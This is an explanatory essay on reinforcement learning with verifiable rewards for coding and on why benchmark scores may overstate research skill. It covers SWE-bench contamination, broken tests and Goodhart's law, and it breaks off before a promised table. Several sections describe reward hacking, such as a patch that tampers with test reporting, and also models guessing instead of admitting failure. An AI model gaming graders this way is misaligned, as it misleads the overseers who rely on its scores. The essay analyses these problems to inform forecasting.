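# Reinforcement learning on gradeable coding tasks and the gap between benchmark scores and research skill

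## What is trained, what is scored and what research requires

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training AI language models. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. AI developers use it heavily on programming, where running a set of tests is often enough to check a result. Programming benchmarks consist of similar tasks, and forecasters read rising scores on them as an early sign that AI systems will take over a large share of AI research. But research also includes work that no program can easily check, such as deciding which question deserves an experiment, so a model could improve much faster at the checkable part of research than at the rest.

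### One coding task in training

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing, which pulls it towards imitating what people wrote. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and rewards results. In the older version of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences estimates how good each answer is. The Allen Institute for AI introduced the name RLVR in *Tulu 3* (2024), where a checking function takes the place of that second model. Training then maximises the average, over prompts x and answers y, of

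v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here v is a fixed positive number if the answer is correct (10 in *Tulu 3*) and zero otherwise. The KL term measures how far the model in training, π, has moved from the model it started as, π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The Allen Institute applied this method to about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction-following. Others were already training on code. In a newsletter post published by the research group Epoch AI, which drew on input from 18 people in the industry, Barber and Denain trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

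Coding suits reinforcement learning because automatic grading costs little. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that with human graders, a model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to judge. With automatic grading, the main limit is computing power.

Suppose adding one month to 31 January in a calendar library crashes the program when it should return the last day of February. To train a model on this bug, a developer needs an environment, which is a task together with its files, tools and grader. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the parts as a problem statement, a working snapshot of the repository (the project's code), a reference solution and a verifier, which is the grader. Reflection AI takes many of its tasks from real changes that programmers made. An AI agent starts with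 the repository as it was before the change, works out how to install and run it, and writes the verifier.

The verifier uses two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests must fail on the old code and pass after the fix. In this example, one would add a month to 31 January. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, to check that the fix hasn't broken something else. One could confirm that 15 March plus one month is still 15 April. Reflection AI runs the verifier on the code before and after the reference change and keeps the task only if the results are as expected.

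The model attempts the task through a harness, the fixed software that runs it step by step and gives it tools to read files, run commands and edit code. It finishes by submitting a patch, a list of changed lines. In Reflection AI's run, the median attempt across all kinds of task took about 12 minutes, and roughly one in fifty took more than an hour. The grader applies the patch in a separate copy of the environment, runs tests that the model has not seen, and marks the attempt as a pass or a fail.

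A model learns little from a single attempt, so the trainer runs the same task several times and compares the results. If three of eight attempts pass, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average reward is 0.375. In the simplest version of the update, the trainer subtracts that average from each reward, which leaves +0.625 for each pass and −0.375 for each fail. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for tasks of medium difficulty. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%.

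Reflection AI started from several million candidate tasks across coding, mathematics and other domains, kept nearly one million, and generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks, too many to grade by hand. Automated grading can handle that volume, but its signal is coarse. As Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, a pass/fail reward does not distinguish careful debugging from much poorer debugging with the same outcome.

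### The same task as a benchmark item

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, predates the RLVR boom. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also edited the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

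Such an item can be simple. In one from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a user reports that the function kernS crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The model gets the report and the code but not the fail-to-pass test, which calls kernS on that input and checks that it returns the right expression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a sound task. Across the benchmark, a median of 51 further tests per task check that existing functions still work, and the reference solutions change about 33 lines on average.

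A benchmark task has the same parts as the calendar task: a statement, a snapshot, a reference solution and hidden tests. Training uses a pass to update the model, while a benchmark counts it toward the percentage of tasks resolved. Barber and Denain list both training and benchmarking among the uses of a single environment, and an employee of one company that builds environments guessed that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one. The tasks themselves can still differ; Reflection AI, for example, excluded tasks that matched its held-out evaluations.

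Grading can also be inaccurate. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings, but the hidden test checks for a deprecation warning with an exact wording that isn't in the issue, so a correct fix would fail. To remove such cases, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and released 500 acceptable ones as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers estimated that fewer than a tenth of those 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. For each task, they had to judge whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that were too easy to satisfy only under a free-form heading for other problems. The review therefore protects more against unfair failures than against undeserved passes.

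### From scores to forecasts

A percentage score on a fixed set of tasks is hard to extrapolate because it stops at 100 and doesn't show how large a job the model could take on. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed a unit that avoids both problems. This unit, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

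To calculate it, the METR team timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, estimated the times for the rest, and ran each model on every task about eight times. They then fitted a curve for the chance of success:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives shorter horizons at higher success rates, such as 80%.

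Forecasters care about the horizon because much of AI research consists of writing and running code. A system that can finish software projects lasting weeks could take over a good part of a research engineer's job, and progress may accelerate if it speeds up the development of its successors. Kwa and colleagues extrapolate to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and list the automation of AI research among the developments that could steepen the trend. Coding scores are attractive as an early indicator because they come out with nearly every new model, long before anyone can observe a change in the pace of research.

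However, they are an indicator based only on work that can be scored automatically. A program scores all 170 of METR's tasks, and the METR team cautions that realistic tasks rarely come with automatic scoring.

### What research requires

A team might want to know whether removing duplicate documents from a model's training data improves the model's reasoning. That project would have five parts, and a program can grade some of them much more fully than others.

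| Part of the work | In this project | Can a program grade it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Deciding that duplicates deserve a month of work ahead of other ideas | No. The payoff comes late, and nobody runs the rejected ideas for comparison |
| Design | Choosing model sizes, control runs and the number of repeats | In part. A program can confirm that a control run exists, but hardly that it isolates the cause |
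| Implementation | Writing the code that removes duplicates and making the training run work | Mostly yes, with tests and speed measurements |
| Interpretation | Judging whether a small gain comes from the change or from chance | In part. Recalculating the statistics is cheap; ruling out other causes may take new experiments |
| Next step | Scaling up, repeating the experiment or dropping the idea | No, for the same reasons as the question |

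Some of the "no" entries do have a right answer. For example, the team will eventually find out whether removing duplicates helps. But a definite answer can still be hard to check. In Toner's example from chemistry, it takes a real experiment to check whether a reaction pathway yields a given substance. For training, a task counts as easy to verify if the trainer can check the result automatically and with few resources.

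When a project's goal is itself a number, such as the time needed to train a small model, a program can score the end result even though choosing what to try took some judgement. Seven of METR's tasks are eight-hour machine-learning engineering problems with numerical scores, and Barber and Denain found a race to train a small language model quickly among the environments for which one company was offering bounties. Tasks like these involve design and choosing next steps, but the model still doesn't choose the question.

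Research skill is the ability to choose questions, design and run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to do next. Decoupling occurs when a benchmark score rises faster than the skill people take it to show. It is a special case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure when people optimise it. This can happen without cheating. If developers spend their effort on implementation because that is what they can grade, a score built from implementation tasks will rise but become an increasingly poor guide to the other four rows of the table.

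A forecast depends heavily on whether the gap is growing. The level gap is the difference between the skill a score suggests and the skill a model has at one date, and the growth gap is the rate at which that difference changes. Kwa and colleagues argue that even if their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, agents would still, in under a decade, handle a large fraction of software tasks lasting days or weeks. This is sound for a level gap, because at the seven-month doubling time they measured for 2019 to 2025, a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or about two years. It does not cover a growth gap. If research skill doubles half as often as the score, the forecast's error grows every year, so adding a fixed delay to the forecast would not correct it.

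People disagree about whether such a gap is opening. Those who expect scores to rise faster than skill argue that developers reinforce what a program can grade, that benchmarks measure the same thing, and that most of the judgement in research is neither trained nor scored. Those who expect general gains reply that a model cannot solve hard coding problems without learning habits that work elsewhere, such as noticing a mistake and backtracking, or breaking a problem into pieces. Toner reports that many people in machine learning hold some version of the second view and also expect automatic grading to spread to new fields, while less technical people tend to be far more sceptical. Her own guess, between the two, is that automatic grading will reach only a small proportion of what people want AI to do, but that training on it will improve other abilities enough for small, hand-made sets of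 examples to cover much of the rest.

Evidence can narrow the disagreement if the checks come in a sensible order. A forecaster can start with the reward and what a model can learn when only passing tests counts. The next check is how much the benchmark differs from the training tasks, because a high score on near-copies of those tasks is little evidence of skill at anything else. The forecaster then needs to remove passes that the model earned by exploiting the grader. After that, the forecaster can ask whether the trained skill carries over to other kinds of task, whether models do worse on work that tests cannot grade, and what direct measurements of research skill show. The answers determine how far to discount the benchmark trend.

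## Working out what a test-based reward can teach

### One reward for three different passes

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at fixing the earlier calendar bug, the crash when a program adds one month to 31 January, and three pass. One passing patch correctly returns the last day of the month when the month is too short. Another handles February but still crashes on 31 March plus one month, a case the hidden tests don't cover. The third leaves the bug in place and tampers with how the tests report their results. This third pass is an exploit, meaning that it comes from reward hacking, which is passing without doing the task as intended. The grader gives all three patches a reward of 1.

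Training then turns the rewards into weights. A common rule for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, as in the simplest update, and then also divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

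R is the attempt's reward. A is its advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the choices in that attempt. With three passes in eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each failure gets −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77.

The sound patch, the partial patch and the exploit all get +1.29. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that under pass/fail rewards the update for a task is the average direction of the passing attempts minus the average direction of the failing ones, all multiplied by the standard deviation. Each of the three patches has a weight of one third in the passing average, and the reward does not distinguish between them.

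The reward is just as coarse within an attempt, because GRPO applies one advantage to everything the model wrote. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that the coding model's average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns during reinforcement learning. If the model follows a foolish hypothesis for 40 turns and then recovers and passes, the foolish turns get the same positive weight as the recovery. Training can separate the two only over many attempts, and only if foolish turns make a pass less likely.

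The same goes for whole approaches. If one approach passes with probability p on a task where the average attempt passes with probability q, it earns p − q more reward than the average. If a serious attempt at a sound fix passes half the time and an exploit passes nine times in ten, training favours the exploit. Better tests can change the ranking. For example, one more test, for 31 March, would take away the partial patch's reward. Training on a test-based reward reinforces whatever raises the pass rate, so how much skill the model learns depends on the tests.

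### Why hard tasks teach little

When each attempt passes independently with probability q, the chance that a group of G attempts all pass or all fail, and so carry no signal, is

qᴳ + (1 − q)ᴳ

The table applies this to groups of eight. The last column divides eight by the share of groups that do carry a signal.

| Success rate q | Groups without signal | Attempts per group with signal |
|---|---|---|
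| 50% | 1% | 8 |
| 10% | 43% | 14 |
| 5% | 66% | 24 |
| 1% | 92% | 104 |

Real data show the same waste. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems, each with a success rate measured over 64 attempts by a small language model, and calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would carry no signal. Larger groups help, except on the 11.2% of problems that the model had solved in all 64 attempts or in none. These figures come from one model and one collection of problems, so the shares would differ for a stronger model on code.

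Developers can cut this waste in several ways. DAPO discards the groups without signal and samples new ones. In a simplified simulation by Bay and Yearick, this took 3.5 times as many samples. Developers can also select tasks by difficulty. The Qwen Team estimated a pass rate for each training task and removed those that were too easy, along with failures that looked like noise.

A third remedy is partial credit. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, rewarded the fraction of requested checks that an attempt satisfied, and gave zero if the attempt broke any existing test. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 checks scores 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests scores zero. This reward can rank the attempts in a group even when none fully succeeds.

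None of these remedies suits research tasks well. In the project on duplicate documents, a grader might have to train several small models to tell whether an attempt succeeded. If grading each attempt takes a day of machine time and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the trainer would need about 104 machine-days to get one group with a signal, according to the table. By comparison, eight coding attempts at 12 minutes each, the median in Reflection AI's run, take about an hour and a half. Selecting tasks by pass rate would drop the research project. Partial credit would keep it, but would reward the parts that a program can check, such as the presence of a control run.

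A rare success also has a large effect on training. When one attempt in a group of eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, about twice that of each pass when three succeed. If the pass was earned, this helps the model learn quickly from a hard problem. In research, however, a small improvement may come from chance, and a grader based only on the final number will reward a lucky run as much as a good idea.

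This kind of training doesn't teach a model to choose questions. All eight attempts start from the same problem statement, so the update only compares ways of answering that question and can't show whether the model should have asked a different one. A trainer could build an environment that lets the model choose the question, but the grader would then have to compare the value of eight different projects.

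Some of this difficulty will ease as models improve. A task with a 1% success rate today may reach 10% with the next model, which would cut the compute needed to get a group with a training signal to a seventh. The compute and time needed for grading will not fall in the same way, because a training run that tests an idea takes the same amount whichever model proposed the idea. Research tasks with fast, numerical results should therefore become usable for training well before other research tasks.

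### The developer as a second optimiser

Scores affect a model outside reinforcement learning too. Developers compare benchmark results to make many of their decisions about which environments to buy or build, how to mix the data, and which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to release.

The Qwen Team reports that it generated about 800,000 gradeable software tasks and removed training material that overlapped with the benchmarks. It also tested different data mixtures on in-house benchmarks and used the results to optimise the model. It compared scores on three coding benchmarks to see whether rewriting web pages into clean text was worthwhile, and one of the scores rose from 54 to 63. It used SWE-bench Verified to see whether the model should practise with many tool-calling formats.

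This is ordinary engineering, and each of these choices may have made the model better. But they let a benchmark influence a model that was never trained on any of its tasks, and removing overlapping data doesn't undo that influence. If two data mixtures are equally good for research but one produces a model that scores three points higher on SWE-bench Verified, the developer will probably choose that one. The developer will probably make the same choice even if the other mixture is slightly better for research, because no measure of research skill is practical to run for every such decision.

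Mehta and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by choosing in advance which checkpoint to evaluate and tuning no training settings on any benchmark. A forecaster can rarely assume the same of a commercial model, whose developer may have compared dozens of versions before publishing a score for one.

### Three parts of a score gain

Suppose a model scores 60% on a coding benchmark and its successor scores 72%. The 12 extra points can come from three sources:

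- **General skill** is improvement that also helps on other kinds of task, such as noticing that an assumption was wrong.
- **Narrow skill** is real improvement at tasks of the benchmark's type that helps little elsewhere. A model might become better at guessing what a project's tests are likely to check, or at working through one particular harness.
- **Contamination or exploits** produce passes without the ability that the task was supposed to require. With contamination, the tasks or their solutions were in the training data.

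If the parts are 5, 4 and 3 points, with general skill contributing the 5, a forecaster who reads the whole gain as general skill overstates it by a factor of 2.4. The parts can also shift while the total stays steady. If the next 12 points consist of 3, 5 and 4, the score has risen as fast as before, but growth in general skill has slowed by 40%. The benchmark trend alone would not show this growth gap.

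The division is less precise than its numbers make it look, because a model may need both general and narrow skill to solve one task. It is still useful, because different tests remove different parts. Fresh tasks of the same form, with a grader that resists exploits, remove the third part. Tasks of a different kind also remove most of the second. The remainder does not measure research skill, since a general improvement in programming helps mainly with the implementation part of a project.

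A model can also seem to improve because the test conditions changed. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that some published gains from RLVR come from comparing a trained model that gets many attempts with an untrained one that gets few. Several of these gains shrink or disappear when both models get the same number of attempts. This fits the view that RLVR "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. The alternative view is that RLVR "broadens" a model by adding solutions it would almost never have reached before training. Tu and colleagues find evidence for both, with broadening more likely after long training and with rewards that favour unusual solutions.

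Sharpening still matters to a forecaster, because an engineer who succeeds on the first try nine times in ten is more useful than one who needs five tries, and reliability becomes more important as projects get longer. But sharpening alone raises a score based on single attempts, so a higher score can't establish that a model can now have ideas it couldn't have before.

Pass/fail rewards may also discourage a model from admitting that it couldn't solve a task, a habit that research needs. Such an admission earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of earning 1. Tu and colleagues' results on factual questions fit this pattern. In one family of models with 32 billion parameters, the ordinary version left 2,492 questions unanswered and the version trained by reinforcement learning left 63, while accuracy on the questions they shared stayed at about 17%. Most of that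 drop had already appeared in a version trained on worked examples alone, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause in this case. Even so, a researcher who rarely says "I don't know" is a poor judge of doubtful results, and coding benchmark scores don't reveal this weakness.

### Variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law can come about in different ways. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

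| Variant | Why the measure misleads | Example with coding scores |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing by a score also selects the errors in it | The best-scoring checkpoint was partly lucky |
| Extremal | The link between score and goal held only in the ordinary range | A person who fixed nearly every such bug would usually be a strong engineer; a model might not be |
| Causal | Someone intervenes on the score, or on a cause of it, and breaks the link | A developer trains heavily on the benchmark's type of task, or solutions leak into the training data |
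| Adversarial | An agent with other aims acts on the score | A model finds a way to pass without fixing the bug |

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. If skill and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected lead in skill is the lead in score times

skill variance / (skill variance + error variance)

Suppose checkpoints differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 2 points, and chance adds an error of the same size. On average, half of a checkpoint's lead then reflects true ability, so one that scores 6 points above the average is probably about 3 points better. Re-running the evaluation on new tasks shows how much of the lead was luck. As long as developers compare about as many versions each year, this effect inflates every score by a similar amount, so the gap between scores and true ability stays roughly constant.

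Under that formula, a higher score still means more skill, though less than it seems, but this can change depending on how the error is distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed error does little damage, but if huge errors are common enough compared with large differences in the goal, the highest scores can go with lower values of the goal. Exploits look more like the second kind of error, because a single trick can raise an attempt from zero to full marks.

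Narrow skill best fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher trains test-taking skills, the students may do better on both, but a good result on one test becomes a weaker guide to the other. Coding scores and research skill may likewise have risen together in earlier models because general ability drove both. If developers raise coding scores by other means, the old correlation is no longer a sound basis for forecasting research skill. This can create a growth gap, because developers can add more such training to each new model.

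Contamination and exploits are cases of manipulating the measure itself. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial variant with the possibly legendary bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. The same thing can happen in training without any intention to deceive, if some attempts happen to pass in a second way and the update makes that way more common.

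### The overoptimisation curve

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from a time when developers relied mainly on learned reward models, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a language model can be optimised against such a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, and optimised a language model against the proxies.

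At first both rewards rose. Later the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL term, so it grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The constant α describes the early gain and β the decline that follows. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the early gain to the regressional effect. They attribute the decline mainly to the extremal effect, because the language model ended up producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same rise and fall and examines how the turning point depends on the number of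 comparisons used to train the proxy.

The curve can't simply be reused to work out how much to discount coding scores, because a program grader makes different errors. A learned reward model becomes less reliable as answers get stranger, whereas a test that adds a month to 31 January grades that case correctly however strange the code is. A program grader's errors come from cases it doesn't test and ways to get around it, and they can appear suddenly when a model discovers one of these gaps or workarounds.

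Reward exploits may also grow with ability. Gao and colleagues found about the same overoptimisation in the two sizes of language model they compared, but they warned that neither was strong enough to manipulate its reward deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that were. The Qwen Team later closed the exploits it knew about, but new ones appeared late in reinforcement learning, and it had to add a rule to block them. How often such exploits produce passes in published scores can be measured separately.

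Decoupling can also happen without a downturn like the one in the curve. A model's research skill can keep improving throughout, but more slowly than its coding score.

### How tests can reward general habits

Training also reinforces good habits that help a model pass tests. Suppose checking its own work raises a model's pass rate by 10 percentage points on every task, while a trick specific to one library raises it by 60 points on one task in twenty. Averaged over all tasks, the trick adds 3 points and the habit adds 10. The more varied the tasks, the more a general habit helps compared with any one trick. The model can still learn both, because it can limit the trick to tasks where it works.

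The design of the environment also matters. Mehta and colleagues, who work at Surge AI and used the company's own tasks, trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model got a detailed specification but could not see the tests for the requested behaviour, so its best way to predict the reward was to write its own tests from the specification. It also got no reference solution, so any evidence that a result was correct had to come from its own work. On repository tasks, breaking one existing test cancelled the whole reward, which gave the model a reason to keep track of what had to stay the same.

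They then compared attempts by the model before and after training. One task asked for default values in both named and anonymous functions. The original model handled and tested only the anonymous form, so its own tests passed and the hidden ones failed. The trained model began with the named example in the specification and then tried further variants. In another task, the trained model had to write a file decompressor with no reference program to check against. It first wrote a compressor so it could make its own test files and confirm that they came back unchanged.

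Good researchers have these habits, and rewarding full and partial passes seems to have been enough to encourage them. The examples come mostly from tasks that the original model failed and the trained one solved, so we can't use them to estimate how common the new behaviour is or to prove which feature of the training produced it. Mehta and colleagues also measured gains on other benchmarks, which are better evidence of whether the habits carry over to other tasks.

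In the project on duplicates, a model with these habits would probably catch a script that deletes too many documents. It could build a small collection with known duplicates, run the script and count what remains. Interpreting a small gain in reasoning is harder to practise on test-graded tasks. Each of the 1,700 tasks came with a precise statement of what a correct result must do. The researcher with the small gain has to work out which other explanations to rule out, with no hidden test to confirm that the list is complete.

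## Checking how close the training came to the benchmark

Suppose a benchmark includes the calendar bug from earlier. A model's training data may have contained the bug report and its fix, and remembering that fix is useless outside the benchmark. The data may instead have contained only other material from the same library, such as its code and release notes, which helps with any work on that library. Or the model may never have seen the library but have practised on thousands of similar bugs elsewhere, which helps with most bugs that come with a clear report.

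| What training included | What it can add to a score | How to detect it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own tasks | Remembered fixes | Ask the model to complete a task from a fragment | Tasks the model can't have seen |
| Other material from the same repositories | Knowledge of file names, conventions and later changes | Rename the code and compare scores | Unfamiliar repositories |
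| Other tasks in the same format | Habits suited to short, test-graded fixes | Compare gains on tasks of another form | A changed format |

Developers disclose most about the benchmark's own tasks. Reflection AI and the Qwen Team both removed training tasks that overlapped with benchmarks. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer coding benchmark, reports that Anthropic went further for its model Opus 4.7 by screening three versions of SWE-bench for problems the model seemed to have memorised and leaving those out of its headline scores. Outsiders have more difficulty finding out how much developers trained a model on the benchmark's format, partly because the trade in purchased environments is mostly hidden from them, according to Barber and Denain.

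### Evidence that models remember tasks

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the solutions, and some tests rejected correct work.

To check whether models had memorized solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 was given the description, the reference solution and the tests. It had 15 turns to find a prompt that drew out details the other model hadn't been given. A judge model rated each answer for new task-specific information, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Gemini, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude quoted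 a code comment word for word, and GPT-5.2-Chat produced an exact fix from a short fragment of the issue.

A model couldn't guess the exact wording of a comment, so these models had certainly seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI presented these cases as examples and gave no rate for the whole benchmark. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from a similar experiment. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece to a model that couldn't see the code, and noted when it came up with details they hadn't yet revealed. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes weaker signs, such as naming the right file, which a model might do just by knowing the library well.

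Researchers can look for signs that a model trained on a benchmark specifically by comparing its memory of benchmark items with its memory of other text from the same repositories. If it recites both equally well, it may just have trained on the repositories as a whole. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, says that Surge AI made this comparison, and that an Opus model given the start of a SWE-bench Verified prompt could recite the rest. He also alleges that Anthropic reported a SWE-bench score for Opus 4.8 without disclosing the contamination his team had found. Surge sells training data and publishes its own benchmarks, so it benefits when people lose trust in public ones.

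### What memory is worth in points

A forecaster can't subtract a recall rate from a score, because a model may remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how much models depend on familiar material. They kept the bug and the tests the same but reworded each issue, renamed the files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote nearby code without changing what it did. For example, a class called QuerySet could become LedgerSuite.

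| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. The models also needed many more steps, mostly to find the relevant code. In one task from the web framework Django, the number of actions rose from 37 to 217, although the final patch was the same.

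To check whether the disguise simply made the code harder to work with, the team applied it to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them (19 tasks) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but the number of solved tasks is small. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on SWE-bench Verified, and losing the same proportion here would have meant only four or five fewer tasks.

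For these models, familiarity raised scores on this benchmark by roughly 6 to 14 points, far less than the 65% recall rate might suggest. There is also no sign that familiarity explains why some models score higher than others, since DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the highest score and lost the least. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and most were small, cheap versions.

### Tests that reject correct work

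Contamination makes scores too high, but they can also be too low if tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI looked for such tests in 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

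In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test for the code checker pylint imports a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. For example, the description of a SymPy task covers one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

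The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so this ceiling, rather than the models, may have caused some of the slowdown. The other 362 tasks may have faults too. Because models usually pass them, their tests are more likely to be too lenient than too strict, and an audit of failures won't find lenient tests.

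Faulty tests also make memory more valuable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which account for 6 points on the full benchmark. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django. A model without that knowledge could write an equally good fix and fail. Near the top of a benchmark like this, a higher score may mainly reflect more exposure to the tasks and their repositories.

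### The same problem in SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The same probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete reference solution. The top score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and their verdicts put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the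 benchmark is broken.

Some of these faults raise scores, because tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark, this was the fault the engineers cited most often, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The other main faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, which mostly make correct solutions fail.

Models must have passed many of the tasks that reviewers considered broken. A published score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but only 531 tasks are sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers', so at least 56 passes came from broken tasks by the first count and 105 by the second. The tests check too little on about 30 tasks by the agents' count and about 69 by the engineers', which leaves at least 26 and 36 passes, respectively, on tasks with other faults. The models may have guessed or remembered what those tests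 required, or exploited the grader, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

Even so, broken tasks can't explain all of the rise. In the worst case under the engineers' count, the early model passed none of the 249 broken tasks and the later one passed them all. The early model would then have passed 170 sound tasks (35%) and the later one 338 (70%). The pass rate on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled in eight months. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from practice on this type of task.

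### Practice without leaked tasks

Developers usually try to keep benchmark tasks out of training, but this may not matter much if similar tasks raise the score just as far. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested this on benchmarks that come with separate training and test questions. They trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another, the "oracle", directly on the test questions. They then gave both copies the test and calculated the Oracle Performance Gap:

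gap = (oracle's score − other copy's score) / oracle's score

A large gap would mean that seeing the test questions gave a real advantage. Two small versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were trained with GRPO. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are below.

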